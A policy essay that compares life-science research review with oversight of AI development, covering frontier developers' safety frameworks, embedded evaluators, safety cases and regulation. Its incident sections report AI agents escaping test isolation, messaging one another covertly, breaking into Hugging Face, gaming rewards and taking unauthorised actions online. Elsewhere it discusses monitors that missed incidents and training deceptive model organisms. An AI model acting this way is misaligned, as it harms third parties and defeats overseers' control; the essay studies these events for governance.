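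The draft would also need far more reviewers than a size threshold does, but universities already have biosafety committees. A start-up that trains a small AI model, by contrast, usually has no outside body to turn to. Like other rules tied to federal money, the draft wouldn't bind private laboratories that receive none, although NIH has asked the public how it might persuade them to comply voluntarily.

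## How AI research is reviewed

University biologists answer to a biosafety committee, but AI research has no standard equivalent. Whether anyone outside the team reviews a risky AI project depends mostly on whether it is an experiment, a training run or a release.

An experiment might measure whether a chatbot can change people's political opinions, or whether a model can break into a computer. In a training run, a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until the model does its tasks better. This can take months and produce abilities that nobody planned. A release lets other people use the model. The developer can withdraw the model later if it stays on the developer's own computers, but can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

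Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release, and so missed dangers that arise during training or while staff use a model internally. Apollo tests models and wanted earlier access, so it isn't neutral, but the accidents of July 2026 support its argument. The model mainly responsible for the worst one was a prototype that its developer never meant to release.

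| Stage | At a university | At a frontier AI developer | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | An IRB, if people are the subjects | The company's own staff | China requires ethics review of some AI research; American rules mostly follow federal money |
| Training run | Usually nobody | The company's safety framework, mainly for the most dangerous abilities | Developers must notify the EU of the largest runs |
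| Release | Journals and conferences, if a paper describes the model | The company's safety framework, sometimes with outside tests | Some US states require reports; the EU can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Why university AI research often escapes review

Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person whom a researcher studies by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. A team that trains a language model on public web pages usually does neither, so an IRB has nothing to review. Pensioners whom a criminal later defrauds using the model do not count as subjects of the research.

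Stanford University tried to fill this gap in 2020 with its Ethics and Society Review. Applicants to the university's main AI grant programme had to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of academics from several disciplines read each statement and could ask for changes or a meeting. The programme released no money until the review was complete.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who created the scheme, reported on its first 41 proposals in 2021. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the range of people the researchers planned to consult, dual use, and who was missing from the data. In a survey, 58 per cent of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all those surveyed were willing to go through it again. Stanford later extended the review to some other grant programmes.

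These results are encouraging for a cheap scheme, but the people who ran it also evaluated it, and the researchers who answered might want another grant. A project can also change without becoming safer. The panel's power depended on the grant money, as with most American rules on biology research, so a professor with a company's backing could do the same work without the panel's review.

Review can also fail when a study clearly involves human subjects. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some posed as people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used a second model to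 guess the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts.

A faculty ethics committee had considered the plan in 2024. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and respect the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The team posted undisclosed AI comments, which the forum prohibited. According to the moderators, the team also switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

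The moderators told their users about the experiment in April 2025, after it was over. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers said that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that asking for consent would have spoiled the test. They also thought the public needed to know how persuasive AI could be. In their draft results, the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

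That finding may well be useful, but the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already studied AI persuasion with a copy of the forum's old posts, without experimenting on its users. A committee with the power to reject the study could have made the team explain why that method wasn't good enough.

### Who decides at the developers

University grants seldom pay for the largest training runs, which take place at a few companies where executives make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff reads reports on a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or his delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

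At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with a "responsible scaling officer". The officer is Sam McCandlish, a company co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, internal councils decide.

| Developer | Who decides | Main evidence | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
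| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review | The board |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice from senior staff | Reports on abilities and safeguards | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | An argument that the model is safe enough, for each dangerous level of ability it has reached | Google's leadership |

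The boards are the only check in the table that might be independent of management. Anthropic's board is more independent than most because a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the company's directors. But directors depend largely on what executives tell them, and blocking a launch could cost the company billions of dollars.

The frameworks also cover release better than training. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, a model with "High" abilities needs safeguards before release, but only a "Critical" one needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

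METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, made an early comparison of three developers' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which found that all three set conditions for halting development. From 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that promise in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin wrote that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop", in a list reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

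Anthropic gave the familiar reason that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. But the old promise was easier to check, because it depended only on whether the safeguards were ready. Under the new one, someone must first judge how far ahead the company is.

In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of public goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. For about eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations. Few companies would volunteer such useful information, but the gap also means that for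 most of a year nobody had checked that the filters were running.

METR reviewed part of the same report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She read the evidence as showing that a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been passed.

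METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Whether that is "dramatic" depends on how the word is defined, as with "substantial risk" in the American policy on biology. Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when it has been crossed. METR could disagree publicly but could not overrule the company.

Readers also could not fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. His argument about an information hazard is reasonable, and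 the information was also commercially valuable to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

### Accidents during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. The models were working as agents, using software tools and pursuing a task for hours without supervision. OpenAI meant to keep the test cut off from the internet, but some of the models reached it and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

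METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody at OpenAI had planned or wanted this, so the closest comparison in biology is a pathogen escaping from a laboratory.

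The test's design contributed. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. A reviewer who knew nothing about hacking could have asked beforehand whether every task had a solution, and what a persistent agent might do if one had none.

OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents in a test leaving each other messages and getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same test, but the people on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff took an internal system offline after agents overloaded it, and found that the agents had gained control of it. The tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood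 the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

OpenAI has since changed its rule for severe alerts. Staff should now pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof, because in June somebody had to decide that the test was dangerous enough to stop. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the June alert reached the right people, so the new rule may matter more than the extra monitoring.

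Hugging Face announced the break-in to its systems on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. It had already reported the attack to the police. OpenAI linked its own models to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The head of Hugging Face said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

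OpenAI then shut down the test and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the prototype. According to the Press Trust of India, the company paused work on its most capable models more widely in September, after an agent in another training run got past its internet controls.

### Investigating the accidents

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, work on its premises for six days. They had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or the earlier incidents in training.

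METR took no payment for the work but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its researchers also wrote, with unusual openness, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. American air-crash investigators don't have this problem, because airlines can't refuse them access.

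The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's fixes would work. These could take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI were enough to establish much of what the agents did, but not why so many people had let the tests continue.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported that its models had broken into real systems in three incidents during security tests built by an outside partner. The partner had left internet access open by mistake, while the models had been told in their instructions that they had none. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was allowed to use the internet.

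Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it about seven months after it happened, while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught it.

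Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer study, it concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and too willing to risk harm to finish a task. Both explanations may be partly right, since a working barrier would have prevented all four incidents. But the first problem can be fixed by closing the internet connection, while the second requires changes to how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff.

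Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August. Outside testers must now keep such tests off the internet by default, confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is out of bounds, and watch it as it works.

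Anthropic had interrupted training before the accidents became known. In February it threw away three days of a training run after a model began to earn rewards by cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 per cent of them. Both steps were real scrutiny because they changed what the company trained. But the company chose when to take them, and it found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms.

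California sued OpenAI in November, and a court may look at the events there more closely than any evaluator has, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and METR could not. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has yet to answer that claim at trial.

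### Safety cases for training

One way to review training in advance is to require a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Industries where failure can kill people have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model, including training it, as well as deploying it. OpenAI followed in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

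For a training run, the main claim might be that the run won't seriously harm anyone outside the company before the next review. The developer would break this into smaller claims and give evidence for each. It might argue that the model can't yet do serious damage, that it couldn't reach anything outside the company even if it could do such damage, and that staff would notice and stop it in time if it got out. The run would be safe enough if, at every moment, at least one of these claims held.

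At OpenAI in July, the models were able to do damage, the barriers didn't hold, and the staff who noticed the early signs let the test continue. A reviewer who read a written safety case in May could have asked what staff would have to see before they stopped a test, and the company would have needed an answer before the alert in June. The safety case itself wouldn't have made the barriers stronger.

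The three claims also need to be independent, which is hard to achieve when the system being tested can reason. Anthropic checked whether its monitoring would have caught its own accidents. Its new live monitors did so reliably, but another type that reviews records afterwards would have missed the most serious accident, because it relied on the model's mistaken conclusion that nothing was real. A developer that counted this monitor as a separate line of defence would have overestimated how well it was protected.

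A nuclear operator must satisfy a regulator before it can switch a reactor on, but an AI developer that writes a safety case for training has to satisfy only itself, unless it lets someone else judge the argument.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to give independent evaluators a place inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have internal controls, a responsible board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

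Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its findings. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially.

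The change in access could be large. Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, but a reader could trust the review more if the company had never had that power.

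OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four outside groups:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
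- Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

For the first time, outsiders have a planned role in reviewing OpenAI's training while it is under way. They can see unfinished models, source code and training data. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

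Those restrictions matter because of what went wrong in the summer. Employees noticed the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who needed to know didn't understand what the employees had found. An evaluator with access to staff discussions, or one a worried engineer could approach privately, might have made the connection.

Staff may also be nervous about talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dismissals will probably make other engineers more hesitant to contact evaluators.

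Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI had presented the programme as a way to meet the accord, without mentioning the promise. The programme is plausibly enough for the accord, which is much vaguer. Apollo Research at least secured the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on the work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce also set out its conditions in advance in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Readers will therefore have some idea of what the evaluators could not see.

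By the end of November, both companies had let evaluators in, though on different terms. The evaluators examine evidence and publish conclusions, but the companies make the decisions. A critical report could still change a training run by alarming directors, investors or legislators. METR's November review of Anthropic will be an early test of this, because it described a danger growing faster than many people had expected.

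### Where a government can say no

The European Union has the strongest legal power over frontier AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models or appoint experts to test them, restrict models, and fine developers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass the computing threshold, but it doesn't have to wait for permission to continue.

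The law is weaker on experiments because it largely excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. However, a developer that intends to sell a general-purpose model in Europe has duties from the start of its main training run. A prototype that a company uses only for research in California might never come under the law. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was a prototype of this kind.

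China's national measures, which took effect in December 2023, require universities, companies and other institutions that do sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the institution. It must review projects before they begin, can reject them, and must check on approved ones about once a year. The rules cover research that could endanger health, the environment or public order even if it has no human subjects, so they include much of the work that an American IRB would not review. In August 2025 the government published a draft of more detailed rules for AI.

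Each institution appoints its own committee, and employees on a company's committee may find it hard to refuse a project their managers want. The authorities must therefore arrange a second review by outside experts for the riskiest work. This work includes highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health, and models that can mobilise public opinion. A Chinese team repeating the Zurich experiment would probably need this second review. The experts might worry at least as much about which opinions the AI spread as about the people it tried to persuade.

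## Which life-science review norms suit AI research

China has given AI researchers a kind of review committee that biologists have had for decades. Other countries could do the same, but each norm of life-science review depends on some fact about laboratories, such as the fact that a virus stays in the freezer until someone takes it out. If AI research lacks the matching feature, a rule copied from the life sciences may add paperwork with little benefit.

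The American system also has faults that nobody should copy. In their proposal on access to pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues complain that committees had to apply vague standards, such as whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. NIH ran much of the system while also funding the research, and it left universities to police themselves. The rules mostly applied only to institutions with government grants.

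### Review before work starts

A biologist names the organism in her proposal and describes what she plans to do to it, so a reviewer can foresee the main dangers. She usually waits months for her grant, which leaves time for a review.

AI experiments often meet the first condition. A plan to test a model's hacking skills can list the tools the model will have and explain how staff will keep it off the internet. A training run is harder to judge, because the developer knows how much computing power and data it will use but not everything the trained model will be able to do.

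Large runs leave time for review. Anthropic postponed the start of its next one from November 2026 to January to meet higher safety and security standards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company that can move the date by six weeks for its own reasons could also move it for an outside reviewer. But a researcher may think of a small experiment and finish it the same morning, so a committee would have to approve a whole programme of similar experiments at once.

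Reviewers would need to approve a long training run in stages. They could approve the plan, then look at test results at agreed points and decide whether the run should continue, as the committees that monitor drug trials do. The law that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November would cover the first stage. As Mathur describes it, the law would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally.

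### Triggers based on outcomes

An outcome trigger works when experts can predict roughly which experiments lead to which dangers. Virologists often can, although they disagree about borderline cases. If a laboratory grows bacteria in low doses of an antibiotic, resistance is an obvious possibility.

The bad outcomes of AI research, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon, are easy to name but hard to connect to particular experiments. A team that trains a model to repair faulty software also makes it better at finding faults to attack. Because general improvements increase many dangers at once, a review trigger that covered any training run with a "non-trivial" chance of a bad outcome might apply to every frontier model. Limiting the trigger to runs with a harmful aim would exclude almost all of them.

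Regulators could instead tie each outcome to a test score, but the result would depend heavily on the test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a 153-participant trial in which mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A trigger based on laboratory tests could miss a model that computer-based tests would catch. Regulators would probably need both, and would have to repeat them as models improved.

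### Graded containment

Biologists match their precautions to the microbe using four biosafety levels. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the company's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as "Inspired by Biosafety Levels". Each ASL is a set of safeguards that a model needs once it has certain abilities.

| Level | Biosafety level | AI Safety Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as baker's yeast; an ordinary bench and careful hand-washing | Very basic systems, such as a chess program |
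| 2 | Microbes that cause moderately serious disease, such as salmonella; limited access, and cabinets for work that makes splashes or droplets | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities but little practical use to an attacker; basic safeguards |
| 3 | Microbes that can kill people who inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium; two sets of doors and air that flows inwards | Models that might help people of modest means make chemical or biological weapons; filters on questions and answers, and better protection against theft |
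| 4 | Deadly microbes, often without a vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus; sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply, in an isolated area | Largely undefined |

Physical containment levels are based on the known properties of a biological agent. Scientists know how tuberculosis spreads and how to treat it before a sample reaches the laboratory, and the sample will have much the same properties next month. A new AI model has no such record, and its developer can measure its abilities only after training has begun, so the developer has to choose safeguards before knowing what they must contain. A microbe also can't study its containment, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test in July.

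Anthropic tried to deal with the first problem by leaving a margin. Its early policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning well before a larger model became dangerous. A year later, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Anthropic (2026) includes this admission in its log of policy changes.

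Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 and has kept them in use. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), issued that month, repeated the company's promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up the promise in February 2026, partly because it had found the levels of ability "far more ambiguous" than it expected, as it explained when announcing version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials end.

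The higher levels were also hard to meet. Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". By contrast, a government that wants a biosafety level 4 laboratory can build one. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

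Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Notes on the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are in an appendix. ASL-3 is still a useful name for a set of safeguards, but the levels no longer determine whether the company may train its next model.

Graded containment could work better if developers started with strict controls and relaxed them later. A hospital laboratory that receives an unidentified and possibly deadly sample can handle it under strict precautions until staff identify it. A developer could likewise train each new frontier model in its most secure computing cluster, then move it somewhere more convenient after testing. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by setting up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur.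 Starting every frontier model under such restrictions would be expensive, and developers would spend the money on many models that turned out to be harmless.

### Reviewers without a stake

Independent review requires qualified people who gain nothing from the project. Many microbiologists have no connection to a given experiment, but biology's institutions have often failed to use them as reviewers. Reason (2025) reported that biosafety advocates wanted gain-of-function research to be overseen by a public body outside the department that funds it, which would require Congress to act.

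The shortage is worse in AI. Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for a company that does it, and many own shares in that company. In some circumstances, Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest to review its Risk Reports. At first the company alone chose them. Anthropic says that since April 2026, its independent trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. Management can no longer pick a friendly reviewer by itself, but the reviewers still can't stop a project.

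Bloomfield and colleagues want a judge who is neither hostile to scientists nor one of their patrons. For AI, a government could charge every large developer a fee and use the money to pay evaluators whom the developers did not choose. Evaluators could then write harsh reports without risking their next contract. The government would also have to resist pressure, especially if it wanted its own companies to win a race with another country's.

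### Incident reporting

People report laboratory accidents when they can recognise them and don't expect to be punished for reporting them. The reports help other laboratories that use similar equipment and make similar mistakes.

AI research meets these conditions better than most research does. A computer can record everything an agent did, whereas a lab technician may never notice that she inhaled a virus. The difficulty is that there are so many records to search. Developers also use similar methods, so a fault in one company's test may well exist in another's. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed one.

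The main change would be to report near misses. NIH's draft biosafety policy would cover some of these, whereas the American state laws on AI focus on critical incidents. OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving one another messages in May, when there was little damage to report. If companies had to send such findings to a confidential national centre, other developers could check for the same behaviour. The centre would have to remove commercial secrets before sharing the findings.

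Staff need protection as well. In early 2026, Anthropic gave employees more ways to report violations of its safety policy, including a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is sensible because people who notice something odd often don't yet know whether it breaks a rule. But an internal channel is of little use if the managers who receive the report want the work to continue.

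### Restricted information

Secrecy gives some protection in biology because a reader of a dangerous paper still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But a trained AI model is a finished product, so anyone who copies it can use its abilities once they have enough computing power to run it. Keeping a model secret therefore matters more than it does for most papers, and a single leak may be impossible to reverse.

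Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Its researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those they rated potentially dangerous were already fully open source. They found no link between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier ones.

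Developers would have to make this decision before release and separate the finding from the model. A team could announce that a certain kind of training produces a dangerous ability, describe the evidence, and let only approved researchers use the model, similar to the graded access proposed for pathogen data. Outsiders would then find it harder to check the claim, so some would need access to the model.

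The model would also need good protection, which is hard even for a rich company. Anthropic said publicly that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Amodei thought this number was typical of what AI was now finding across the industry.

### A power to stop

A body can stop research only if it controls something the researchers can't do without. American biology agencies control grant funding. They also rely on the work being safe once it stops, which it usually is when the samples go back into the freezer.

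A training run is technically easy to stop because staff can save the unfinished model and resume later, whereas a biologist who halts an animal study may have to start again. However, no outsider has the power to order a stop. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but this gives nobody else the right to require a pause.

Anthropic did slow down in November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Mathur described the delay to the next training run. Both were reporting on an essay by Amodei, who said that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was a lot in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. The delay was a real sacrifice, but the company set the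 terms and can end the delay when it likes.

Amodei also asked for regulators who could block a commercial release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Giving regulators that power would require a law, because frontier developers don't depend on federal grants. The law should also set deadlines and allow appeals, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. A regulator that can delay a company indefinitely can do great damage by being slow or wrong.

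### A study of deception, step by step

Suppose a university lab wants to train a small language model to deceive people, in order to test ways of detecting the deception. AI safety researchers sometimes call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. The work is meant to prevent harm, but it deliberately creates a dangerous trait.

The July 2026 biology policy would not apply to this study because all seven of the policy's outcomes concern a biological agent. Hypothetically, an agency could replace "biological agent" with "AI model" and change nothing else.

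The investigator would first have to attest whether her project was dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), potential DGOF or neither, and her university would have to vouch for her answer. The third outcome on the U.S. Government's list includes helping an agent to evade detection. A model trained to deceive is supposed to be hard to detect, so she is deliberately seeking this outcome. The first outcome, making an agent more harmful, might also apply.

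Whether the study is forbidden therefore depends on the other half of the definition, significant negative consequences for society. A small model that gives deceptive answers about the contents of an invented email can't do much damage. On that view the answer is "neither", and a committee may never read the proposal. But the policy also counts information hazards. If the same training method would make a much larger model deceptive, publishing it could help someone do harm. Nobody may know whether it would, and the study may be partly meant to find out.

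The same proposal could be exempt or banned, and the procedure is worst at handling the cases in between. No reviewer can approve dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research for federal funding, so a sympathetic university might call the study "potential DGOF" to get it reviewed. The university's institutional review entity would then help with the risk-benefit analysis. Its members would be life scientists, but an AI version would need people who understand how models learn. The national board's required fields include cybersecurity and ethics but not machine learning, though the board may add others.

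Next, the researcher would have to change the experiment so that no DGOF took place. She could use a smaller model, keep it off the internet, train it to lie about only one subject and delete it afterwards. These steps would reduce the possible harm, but the model would still deceive, because deception is the subject of the experiment.

The review timetable wouldn't suit AI research either. The board has 90 days to make a recommendation, but training a small model might take an afternoon. The researcher may want to train 200 slightly different versions, and the local committee has to check her work only once a year.

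She would also have to stop and tell the authorities within 24 hours if the work might have become DGOF unexpectedly. A biologist may see an unexpected result in a dish, but this investigator has trained her model to mislead people, so its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it is harmless. She would be least likely to notice the most serious surprise, a model that had learned to hide what it could do.

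The rule would be strictest for small academic studies, because a company without federal money could train a far larger deceptive model without being subject to it.

A better rule would base the level of review on how much harm the model could do if it escaped or someone copied it. Researchers could start work on small models with no access to outside systems after sending the university a brief notice. Larger models would need secure computers, independent reviewers and a decision about publication before training began. Under the biology policy, reviewers are to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, and an AI policy would need a similar provision for research on detecting dangerous models.

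### AI systems that do science

The biology policy assumes that a person chooses the experiment and can attest to it in advance. This assumption is weakening. In the 2000s Ross King and his colleagues built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them. Chan and colleagues report that, more recently, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA correctly in three trials. But they knew of no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

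An investigator's signed form may not cover experiments that an AI system chooses afterwards. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a plan for the field's next two years, argues that current biosecurity policy doesn't deal with capable models connected to remotely controlled laboratories. It is also unclear who is responsible for a decision when such systems work across several institutions. The plan calls for a reliable way for people to override the system, and for screening and records at the point where software starts to control equipment.

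In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) suggest that funders and institutions could require tests before anyone deploys an AI agent with tools for biology, chemistry, automated experiments or hacking. The agent would have restricted abilities and leave records comparable to those kept in biosafety. A person would have to authorise any physical experiment it started, and the system would log the approval. Some of the authors build AI research systems, so they have a reason to prefer rules that let the work continue. The group also admits that nobody has settled what an effective approval step looks like in a working laboratory.

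They would like IRBs and the companies that run experiments for remote customers to adopt this rule. IRBs seem a poor choice, since most of these experiments have no human subjects. A biosafety committee would suit the biological ones better.

Human approval can also become a formality, as King (2026) warns in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. If a system proposes 400 experiments in an eight-hour day, one person has 72 seconds to review each. King's safeguards include institutional review for dual-use risk, human authorisation, incident reporting and physical interlocks, which are devices that stop a machine regardless of its software's commands. With interlocks, a committee could approve a range of organisms, materials and procedures in advance, and the equipment would block anything outside that range. The person on duty would then have fewer, more unusual requests to examine.

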